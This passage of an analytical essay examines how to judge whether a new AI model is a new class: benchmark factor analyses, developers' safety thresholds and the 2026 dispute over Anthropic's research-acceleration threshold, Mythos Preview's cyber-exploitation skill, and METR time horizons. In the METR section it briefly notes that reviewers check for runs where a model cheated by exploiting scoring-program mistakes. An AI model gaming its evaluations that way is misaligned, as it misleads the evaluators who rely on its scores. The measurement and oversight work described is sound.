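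The first component captured about half the variation in the scores behind the ECI. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model scores high on it by doing well at everything. The second component had positive weights on tests where a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer or building factories in the game Factorio, and negative weights on tests of vision and on FrontierMath Tier 4. Burnham at first took a high score to mean that a model was good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague who looked at the same numbers said "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models, and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's.

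The evidence for this second component is weak. The component was hardly larger than one that random numbers would produce. Many models also had no score on some benchmarks, and Burnham filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may make the table look more regular than it is. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents. It also persisted from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, so a new Claude model that was strong as an agent and unremarkable at mathematics would be unusual for the field but typical of Anthropic.

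### A test for an unusual profile

A tester can check whether a new model has an unusual mix of abilities by predicting its score on each benchmark from its general score and looking at the residuals, the differences between the observed and predicted scores. The predictions can come from Epoch AI, which publishes a curve for each benchmark in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that gives the expected score for a model with a given ECI. The residuals for earlier models show how large a difference is normal.

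Here is an invented example.

| Test | Predicted | Observed | Residual | Typical residual of earlier models | Residual as a multiple of the typical one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 82 | +2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Mathematics | 60 | 61 | +1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| Search in long documents | 40 | 55 | +15 | 5 | 3 |

The first two scores are about what the model's general level predicts, but the third is far outside the usual range. Scores move faster in the middle of the logistic curve, but that alone doesn't explain why the third stands out. In the units of that curve (with a slope of 1), the three residuals are 0.13, 0.04 and 0.61. The tester should calculate the general score without the document test, because otherwise the 55 would raise the prediction it is compared with.

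Large residuals also turn up by chance when there are many tests. If residuals follow a bell curve, and "typical" means one standard deviation, about 5% of them are more than twice the typical size. OpenAI's April table for GPT-5.5 had 37 tests. If the tests were independent, a table of that length would have an 82% chance of containing at least one such residual, and about a 10% chance of containing one more than three times the typical size. A company's most impressive row is therefore weaker evidence than it seems if the company picked it after seeing the results.

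Even a residual too large to be chance may have an ordinary explanation. The training data may have included the test's questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination and lets the model succeed by remembering the answers. Or the developer may have trained the model on thousands of tasks in the same format as the test. Such training is legitimate, and if it improves a whole ability, the model does have a different mix, but it may improve little beyond the score on that test.

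For this reason the test needs several measures of the same ability, preferably from different developers. Suppose the tester adds two more benchmarks for searching long documents, and the model is expected to score 50 and 45 on them. If it scores 63 and 58, it probably has an unusual ability to handle long texts. If it scores 51 and 44, the 15-point residual is specific to one benchmark and is almost no evidence about the model's abilities.

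GPT-5.5's large gains over GPT-5.4 on very long inputs are a good candidate for this test. The gains alone don't show that GPT-5.5 is unusually good at long inputs for its overall level, because GPT-5.4 may have been unusually weak at them for its own level. In that case, GPT-5.5 would only be typical. Settling this would take scores on the same tests from many other models.

### How many abilities do the benchmarks measure?

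The residual test assumes that one general score is the right starting point, but researchers disagree about that. Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?* that earlier analyses found three factors in one collection of scores and eight in another. The number of factors depends partly on the rule for deciding when a factor is large enough to keep.

Kearns thought the general factor was partly an illusion. He analysed 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. Models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and he concluded that it mostly reflected size. His alternative, the structured capabilities model, explicitly includes size as an influence on each ability and relates ability to scores by an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line.

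The dominant factor then split into three, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, and the second on tasks that need some grasp of meaning, such as spotting sarcasm. The third was strongest on keeping track of things over several steps, and it appeared mainly in the largest models. A new ability that arrived late in a series of models would produce roughly this pattern.

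Kearns's results only weakly support his claim that the improvement came from separating size from ability. He also fitted a version with the S-shaped curve and no term for size, and its three main factors had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve therefore seems to be the main reason the general factor split. How a researcher relates scores to abilities can change how many abilities there appear to be.

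He then checked whether the factors could predict results on a task left out of the analysis. Their average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for a method using principal components. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

Zhu examined whether, for more recent models, benchmarks that imitate paid work measure anything that academic ones don't. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of 6 July 2026. It covered twelve benchmarks, four of them about paid work, and 421 configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort. The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu set the hypotheses and thresholds before the analysis and reported the two hypotheses that failed.

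In a structural test, the four work benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. When the analysis included three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and only that factor met the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, which compares the data with random numbers.

A predictive test checks whether several factors predict a benchmark better than one overall score. Zhu left out each work benchmark in turn and predicted it from the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the left-out scores, and three factors explained 81%. The squared error fell by 0.037, with a 95% interval of 0.019 to 0.055, so the gain was small but probably real.

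The two tests disagree because they require different amounts of evidence. With 96 rows, a second factor has to be large to be distinguished from noise, whereas a slight improvement in prediction is easier to detect. However, the gain became a loss when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although those methods fitted the data worse overall. Three factors also predicted the eight other benchmarks better. The gain is therefore evidence that one number leaves something out, but not that models have a special ability for paid work.

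Zhu's figures weaken OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 had improved most at practical work. In those figures, a model's average score on other tests predicts most of its success at such work. A claim that a model has a different mix of abilities has to rest on the part of its success that the average doesn't predict.

### A factor describes a population

A factor comes from differences between models, so it need not correspond to any part of a single model. Suppose every company has one team for coding and another for mathematics, and both teams make the same progress each year. Across models, the two scores will rise together and factor analysis will find one general ability, even if each model writes code and solves equations by entirely separate means. An ability can also exist in every model without producing a factor. If all models were equally good at spelling, spelling would produce no factor,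 because a factor needs variation between models.

Burnham describes these possibilities as two worlds. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them, so developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Burnham takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. A new benchmark unlike anything in the training data might help distinguish the two worlds, but outsiders don't know what is in that data, so they can't tell what would be unusual for a model.

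The choice of models also affects the result. Epoch AI cautions that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlations between benchmarks. Zhu found that the first factor followed release dates closely. When Zhu removed the part of each score that the release date predicts, the factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the estimate was uncertain enough that there may have been no fall. A test of whether a new model has a different mix of abilities should therefore compare it mainly with models released within the same few months.

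Kearns doubts that language models form a population in the statistical sense. Companies may release only the ones that do well in private tests, and the set of models changes much faster than a human population does. This matters most for new-class claims, because the loadings come from earlier models and a model that worked very differently might not follow them. Large residuals in many unrelated areas would be a reason to distrust the general score, since it would no longer predict much. They would also be a reason to look for a new internal organisation, the stricter standard that Krakauer and colleagues proposed, but they would not prove that the model had one.

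### Choosing the abilities first

Researchers can also decide which abilities matter before looking at any scores. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, object that factors extracted from scores are hard to interpret and change depending on which models and benchmarks are sampled. The companion *ADELE technical blog* adds that a factor analysis needs tests of nearly every relevant ability, and that psychologists took decades to assemble such tests for people.

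Their alternative rates the demands of each question on 18 scales. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty. Each runs from 0 to 5 or more. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on all the scales, following written rules with examples for each level. The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models and plotted how each model's success fell as each demand rose. They used those curves to estimate each model's ability on every scale.

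Abilities and demands are on the same scales, so one can compare them directly. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands 4 on the second scale, where the model has only 2, and its strength on the third scale doesn't make up for that.

A profile of this kind doesn't depend on which other models are in the sample, so it suits comparisons between a new model and its predecessor. The two scales for other sources of difficulty help with the problems of the residual test. One, atypicality, rates how unusual a question is. If a 15-point residual came mostly from common questions, contamination would be a likely explanation. The other, volume, separates hard questions from long ones, such as ten easy additions that all have to be right.

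Zhou and colleagues found that larger models mainly had more knowledge, while models that reason at length before answering were better at logic and at working out what other people know and believe. Such a change in the mix of abilities could support the claim that reasoning models, as a group, are a new class of intelligence. AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI* describes a gain in understanding what a user is asking. That description overstates the result if it is based on test questions about what other people believe, such as where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was out.

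People chose the scales and another language model did the rating, so different scales might give a different profile. But the scales can at least be tested by how well they predict performance. The researchers report that demand ratings predicted success on new tasks and benchmarks better than methods without interpretable scales did.

### Ten domains of human ability

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests for this in ten domains taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a psychological theory that sorts human abilities according to a century of factor analyses. Each domain counts for 10% of the total score.

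| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 scored seven points in reasoning, where GPT-4 scored zero, but both models scored zero in storing new memories. Someone could cite the reasoning score to argue that GPT-5 is a new class of intelligence, or the memory score to argue that it isn't. In August 2026 the project's page still listed only these two models, so there are no official scores for GPT-5.5, Mythos Preview or Astra.

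*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that naming the domains in advance stops a system from passing by excelling at a favourable selection of them. It also notes that the definition leaves open whether it is enough for a model to perform well when prompted.

The total is harder to defend. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new is generally intelligent at all, yet under equal weights such a system loses only ten points from its total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise criticises the simple average because it lets strength in one domain make up for a complete lack of ability in another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores before taking a root, would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero. That seems too harsh, since it would hide all the progress between them,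 but it shows how much the total depends on the averaging method.

Human abilities may also be the wrong categories for models. Psychologists group certain skills together because people who are good at one tend to be good at the others, but models may not follow the same pattern. Kearns describes an analysis of 591 models in which Ilić and Gignac couldn't get an acceptable fit using ability groups from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Zhou and colleagues left out processing speed and working memory because they think these reveal little about an AI system. The ten domains are a reasonable way to compare a model with an educated adult, which is their intended purpose, but they may be a poor way to find out how models differ from one another.

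### Does an evaluation need a theory of capability?

All these methods rely on assumptions to turn scores into claims about abilities. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state those assumptions as a theory of capability, an account of what it means to be able to do a task and how that ability produces scores. Reporting average accuracy implies a simple theory, in which every question is equally informative and errors are random. The ECI implies another, in which success depends on the gap between a single ability level and a difficulty level. A third kind of theory specifies which skills each question requires.

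Jo and Wilson applied four theories to the results of seven small open models on eight tasks. The rankings were mostly similar, but the interpretations differed. One model was equally accurate on a word task and a sarcasm task, but a theory that accounted for difficulty rated its ability higher on the word task because those questions were harder. Several models did badly at recommending films, and a theory in which this task relied on social reasoning rated them low in social reasoning. When the researchers added world knowledge as a further skill, low world knowledge explained much of the poor performance, and the ratings for social reasoning rose markedly even though the models' answers were the same.

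One proposal is for evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" that explains what a higher score means, which skills the tasks involve, which conditions the test held fixed and whether other theories lead to the same conclusion. The last item would be especially useful for claims that a model has a different mix of abilities. If a model's special strength disappears when evaluators use an equally plausible list of skills, the apparent strength may result from the choice of list.

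Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, reject the search for a hidden ability. They argue that people want to know how well a model does across many tasks and how reliably its success declines as the tasks get harder. In their view, both are observable, and adding a quantity called intelligence behind them predicts nothing more. They report that models' scores on two ARC tests, which the tests' makers present as tests of intelligence, did not match how people ranked the same models' answers. An engineer could object more bluntly that nobody needs a theory of what an average score means if the score is good enough for choosing a model.

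This is a serious objection, and Zhu's small gain from using three factors gives it some support. A theory of capability should have to predict results that a plain average misses. But Dhar and colleagues also rely on assumptions, because someone has to choose the range of tasks and decide which are harder. Their approach works best for claims about how broadly useful a model is. A company that says its model has a new mix of abilities is already assuming that separate abilities exist, so it should be able to name them and say which scores would show it was wrong.

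## Has it crossed a line set in advance? Safety thresholds and cyber skill

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards. The developer sets both the level and the safeguards in advance in its safety policy, so it has less freedom than usual to wait for the scores before deciding what its new model is best at. No other sense of "new class" has consequences of this kind. OpenAI, for example, treated GPT-5.5 as High in cybersecurity and GPT-6 Astra as Critical. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

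### The written thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers abilities that could lead to severe harm. According to The Decoder, OpenAI counts a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI tracks cybersecurity, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI that improves itself. The table paraphrases the cyber levels from the version announced in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It also gives the two ways of meeting the AI research threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

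| Threshold | What has to be true | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes a bottleneck to large-scale cyber operations, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice | Holds back release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal | Applies safeguards during development too |
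| Anthropic, replacement | Models could stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost | Pursues ambitious security research, logs all critical development work, tests models and safeguards harder, and opens its risk reports to outside review |
| Anthropic, acceleration | AI progress runs at twice the normal pace, plausibly in large part because AI has automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further | The same |

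None of these definitions includes a test with a passing score. Someone has to decide which flaws matter in practice, which targets are well defended and how many count as "many". Anthropic admits it can't yet specify which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold, and asks for a reasoned argument instead.

At OpenAI and Anthropic, the people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold work for the company that wants to sell it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership decides. At Anthropic, internal experts draft a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company.

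The consequences of crossing a threshold are also not entirely fixed. Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. In its policy, it promises to delay development to contain catastrophic risk if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, so the promise doesn't apply in a close race.

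Anthropic's list of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage their users, and automated research, but not cyber skill. The company's published notes on versions 3.1 to 3.3 don't mention removing a cyber threshold. Anthropic therefore seems to have acted outside the list when it kept Mythos Preview from general release, which was the most drastic response to a model's hacking skill up to then.

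### What it means to double the pace

The acceleration route has the most precise wording, but its threshold depends heavily on what counts as normal progress. Progress compounds, so doubling its pace means squaring the yearly multiple. In Anthropic's illustration, computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, which together make training 9 times as effective. A year at double pace would make it 81 times as effective. An earlier version of the policy estimated normal progress at 35 times a year, which put the threshold at roughly 1,000 times. The 9 is only an example, so the difference doesn't prove that Anthropic lowered the threshold.

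Under the current policy, the pace has to be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. If Anthropic would expect 15 points a year on its capability index and had once sustained 18, the threshold would be 36 points a year, double the higher figure.

Doubling the pace of progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the pace of progress had only about doubled. If the threshold referred to productivity, the company would have crossed it long ago by its employees' own account.

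Anthropic ruled out that reading on 2 April 2026, five days before it announced Mythos Preview. It said that readers had found the earlier wording ambiguous and that the change didn't significantly alter the policy. The timing is awkward because a threshold is supposed to be set before the test. But the 2025 version was already about growth in effective computing power, so the clarification is consistent with what the company meant before.

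### How Anthropic judged Mythos Preview

When Anthropic had to decide in April whether Mythos Preview met the research threshold, its task-based tests could no longer help much because the model scored close to the maximum on them. A low score on such tests can rule out a dangerous ability, but a near-perfect score doesn't show whether the model can do a researcher's whole job or only the tested tasks. In February, when Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 against an older threshold for automating entry-level research, it had already warned that ruling out that level of ability required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

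One of those assessments was a survey of 18 staff. One respondent thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so with three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it didn't do so this time.

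One in 18 is about 6%. If the 18 were a random sample of Anthropic's researchers, the share of all its researchers who agreed could plausibly be anywhere from well under 1% to 27%. A larger survey would narrow that range but still measure opinion. The one person who agreed could be right if they had worked with the model on the right tasks and the other 17 had not.

In May, METR (2026) made similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report. It concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's own research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic relied on another small survey for Mythos Preview, which is open to the same criticism.

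The survey is relevant to the replacement route. A model that can't replace one junior researcher can't replace the whole research staff, so a confident "no" about the junior researcher would rule out replacing the staff. The survey has almost no bearing on the acceleration route, because a model that helps every researcher work twice as fast may speed up the company a great deal without being able to replace anyone.

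That route mattered more, because Anthropic's own index showed its progress speeding up by a factor of 1.9 to 4.3. Anthropic still judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold because of what it believed had caused the speed-up. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and concluded that they had made them without significant help from AI. It described these interviews as its most direct evidence but also the hardest to share, since the details would reveal its research.

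Anthropic also followed up on claims by staff that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than the staff had first thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach a person had specified. Such follow-up is useful because it can expose exaggerated claims, though Anthropic acknowledged that looking only at positive claims introduced some bias. This method can't find contributions that nobody noticed.

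*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report for February to July, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before because its best task-based tests had saturated.

### The dispute of November 2026

In that August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. On an index that used to rise by 15 points a year, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is less than half a point a year. Errors in the models' scores could easily hide a difference that small.

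METR therefore considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it hadn't. For October, METR estimated about a doubling, probably due mostly to AI. In a comment that thezvi quotes, Ajeya Cotra read METR's findings alongside Anthropic's policy and thought the company appeared to have already crossed the acceleration threshold.

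Anthropic's position changed within days. In the 2 November version of the prospectus for its planned public share sale, it warned that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and wrote that it didn't consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it amended the prospectus again to say it had determined that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Playtech.ro's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which relays reporting by Gizmodo, gives the same account.

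The two November statements are consistent, as Zinner points out. The policy counts a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, and the system card was about one model while the prospectus was about the company's direction. Counting expectations is reasonable because benchmark scores measure finished research, so a company that waits for them to confirm an acceleration will act late. Anthropic admitted in the prospectus that it had previously recognised a significant acceleration only after it happened.

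But outsiders can't easily check this expectation. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but couldn't publish them because Anthropic redacted them. Companies also have legal reasons to err on the side of disclosing risks in a prospectus, so the change of wording may partly reflect a different standard of caution. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who defended the redactions, promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy.

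It is also unclear what the determination triggers. Under the policy, a risk report needs at least one full external review if it is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic has now met the threshold but has not named a model that crosses it. It wrote that it was still evaluating the implications.

Even if the determination is correct, it is of little use for a new-class claim. The acceleration route concerns the pace of a whole company, which can double through many ordinary releases. The replacement route does describe what models can do, but the evidence on it counts against the claim. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, as CNA's *Anthropic's models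 improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports.

### Was Mythos Preview a leap in cyber skill?

Cyber skill is easier to measure than research ability, because a program can often check whether an attempt succeeded. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it claimed "a leap" in two skills: finding flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) examines the public evidence for each.

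To measure exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single score, using a modified version of the method behind its general index. It then compared each model with the leading models' straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview on 7 April, and the model's score was what the trend predicted for early November. GPT-5.5 came out on 23 April with a score that the trend predicted for late July. The gap between the two models was about three and a half months of progress. The intervals overlap, so the gap may have been smaller, but even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval is well above the trend.

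Sceptics had reason to think the two models were about equal. Some early comparisons used a checkpoint, a copy of Anthropic's model saved during development, that was close to GPT-5.5 but weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners in April. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined the April version and found a difference between it and GPT-5.5.

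Many of the tests were also close to saturated, which hid the difference even when testers had the right version. A benchmark can saturate well below 100% if some of its tasks are faulty. Epoch estimated that about 5% of the tasks in CyberGym, a large test based on past software flaws, were described too vaguely to be solvable, so it treated 95% as a perfect score. ExploitGym's developers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the tasks in their newer test were solvable, and Epoch set the maximum at 65%. On that scale, a model that solves 39% of all the tasks counts as solving 60% of the solvable ones. Epoch found that its results hardly changed with any maximum of 50% or more.

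The index still has weaknesses. Much of Mythos Preview's lead comes from ExploitGym, another new test called ExploitBench, AISI's simulated networks and a test that Anthropic made. The scores also come from different testers with different rules. Most tests allow one attempt per task, but Anthropic's allows eight and one of OpenAI's allows sixteen. The wide interval for Mythos Preview is therefore as important as the 7 months.

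It is also unclear whether the model was unusually good at hacking in particular or at most tasks. On Anthropic's general index, it was about five months ahead of the company's earlier trend, which is within the interval of 3 to 13 months for its lead in cyber skill. The comparison is rough because the general trend is based on Anthropic's models, while the cyber trend is based on the field. But if both leads were about the same size, the cyber result would be evidence of a generally stronger model rather than a different mix of abilities.

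### Completing a whole attack

AISI's simulated networks, called cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out an entire attack without help. Two of these ranges are The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, and Cooling Tower. The score is usually the average number of steps a model completes, so a model that always stops halfway still scores about 50%.

According to Epoch AI, the April version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, and every other model failed all ten of its attempts. This supports calling Mythos Preview's success a first, because the earlier models had a fair number of tries at the same task. But ten attempts can't establish that the earlier models lacked the ability, since a model with a 10% chance of success would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time. Ten failures are good evidence only that the chance was below about 26%, while Mythos Preview's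 three successes are consistent with a chance from 7% to 65%.

A small improvement can also lead to a completed attack, because a slightly higher success rate at each step greatly raises the chance of getting through them all. The average number of steps completed would help show whether that happened here. AISI didn't publish that figure for Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, so Epoch couldn't include the result in its index.

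CyScenarioBench, a test by the security firm Irregular, also requires models to complete whole tasks. The table compares its results with those of a private test at Anthropic, in which models look for flaws in software and try to exploit them. The figures for the private test are the share of cases in which the model at least crashed the program.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
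|---|---|---|---|
| Whole tasks completed | 16.6% | 29.2% | 36.7% |
| Crashes triggered | 61.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |

Mythos Preview is clearly better than Opus 4.8 on both, but Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, is only modestly better than Mythos Preview. A company's next release can be a much smaller improvement than its last. But Opus 4.8 is a later model than Mythos Preview, so the table can't show how far ahead of its predecessors Mythos Preview was.

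### Finding flaws

The case for a leap in finding flaws is weaker. No public benchmark for this skill was hard enough to separate the best models, so Epoch counted the serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations that had used Mythos Preview to secure their software through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

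The rise coincided with both the new model and a great deal of new spending. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and OpenAI had a similar programme. If the number of flaws found grows in proportion to spending on the search, spending 3.6 times as much would produce the same rise with no improvement in the model. Nobody has published a test of an earlier model searching the same code on the same budget, which would settle the question.

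There is some evidence that earlier models could have found much of it. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. Recognising a flaw in a piece of code may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines, so this doesn't show that a small model would have discovered these flaws. But defenders can run many cheap searches at once, which may partly make up for a model's weakness.

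A more realistic test comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Many people had already examined its code, and its maintainers had reportedly run several AI tools over it before Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than the earlier tools had.

This result could mean that Mythos Preview is little better at finding flaws than earlier tools, or that curl had few flaws left to find. Epoch leans towards the view that earlier AI was already very good at finding flaws. A better experiment would use code with a known number of hidden flaws, so testers could see what each model missed.

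Other users were more impressed. The browser maker Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though it didn't find entirely new classes of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks reported that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Epoch AI cautions against treating these companies as neutral, because they received free access. Their reports also seldom distinguish Mythos Preview from other recent models.

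The clearest improvement was that people had less checking to do. The internet company Cloudflare and curl's maintainers both noticed few false alarms, probably because a model that can exploit a flaw can also confirm that it is real. Suppose a tool reports 100 possible flaws, 10 of them real, and each takes an hour to check. That is ten hours of work for every real flaw. If a better model finds the same 10 but reports only 20 in total, that falls to two hours. A small team without time to check 100 reports could still check 20.

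On this evidence, Anthropic's claim holds for exploiting flaws but is unproven for finding them. Even so, Epoch thought releasing the models widely would probably change cybersecurity, because defenders would have to fix flaws much faster.

### Where the line falls

None of these measurements identifies a natural place for a threshold. Cyber skill rises gradually on Epoch's scale, so someone has to choose where to put the line. Suppose a company sets its Critical threshold at 100 on such a scale, and three successive models score 90, 99 and 101. Only the third is Critical, although the second is much closer to it than to the first. Like a speed limit, the threshold can still be useful, but the safeguards change abruptly there even though ability rises gradually.

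A developer may also apply a label such as High before it knows that a model has reached the threshold. In December 2025, OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). It had some reason to, because scores on a set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. But if OpenAI presumes that new models could reach High, that rating for a later model such as GPT-5.5 is weak evidence that it could do something its predecessors couldn't.

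OpenAI was equally cautious about Astra at first. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level, citing internal evaluations and expert assessments. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, describes those evaluations as preliminary. The August statement shows that OpenAI no longer had evidence that Astra was below the line, but not that it had evidence Astra was above it. By the model's release in September, OpenAI was treating Astra as its first Critical model.

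Applying safeguards before it is clear that a model has crossed the line is sensible when missing a danger would do far more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a company applies its strictest safeguards whenever it sees at least a 20% chance that a model has crossed. A model with a 20% chance then gets the same safeguards as one with a 95% chance. Of ten models with a 20% chance each, about eight will be under those safeguards without having crossed the line.

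In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi expects that if a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find some other way around it. He also expects developers to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it was obviously dangerous but fell short of the written definition. If he is right, whether a company says a model has crossed a threshold will depend more on its opinion of the danger than on the definition it wrote.

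## Can it work longer without guidance?

Greg Brockman said that what was special about GPT-5.5 was "how much more it can do with less guidance". This could be true in two ways. A model might get through a long job without losing track or giving up, or it might need less explanation at the start because it can work out what the job requires. Most of the public evidence is about the first.

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. After an update in May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still listed GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a measurement.

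### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It pays skilled professionals to attempt them as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools that the model will get. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if three people take one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, METR uses estimates.

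The model then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it cheated, for example by exploiting a mistake in the scoring program. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, to the logarithm of task length. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success at length } t) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $h$ is the 50% time horizon, since a task of exactly that length gives $\sigma(0)$, or 50%. The number $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. The 80% horizon is where the same curve crosses 80%, which works out as

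$$h_{80} = h \times 2^{-1.39/\beta}$$

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours and a $\beta$ of 0.7. The curve predicts these success rates.

| Task length | 15 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The 80% horizon is 30 minutes, a quarter of the 50% horizon. The two are much further apart when the curve is flatter. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's horizons as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%.

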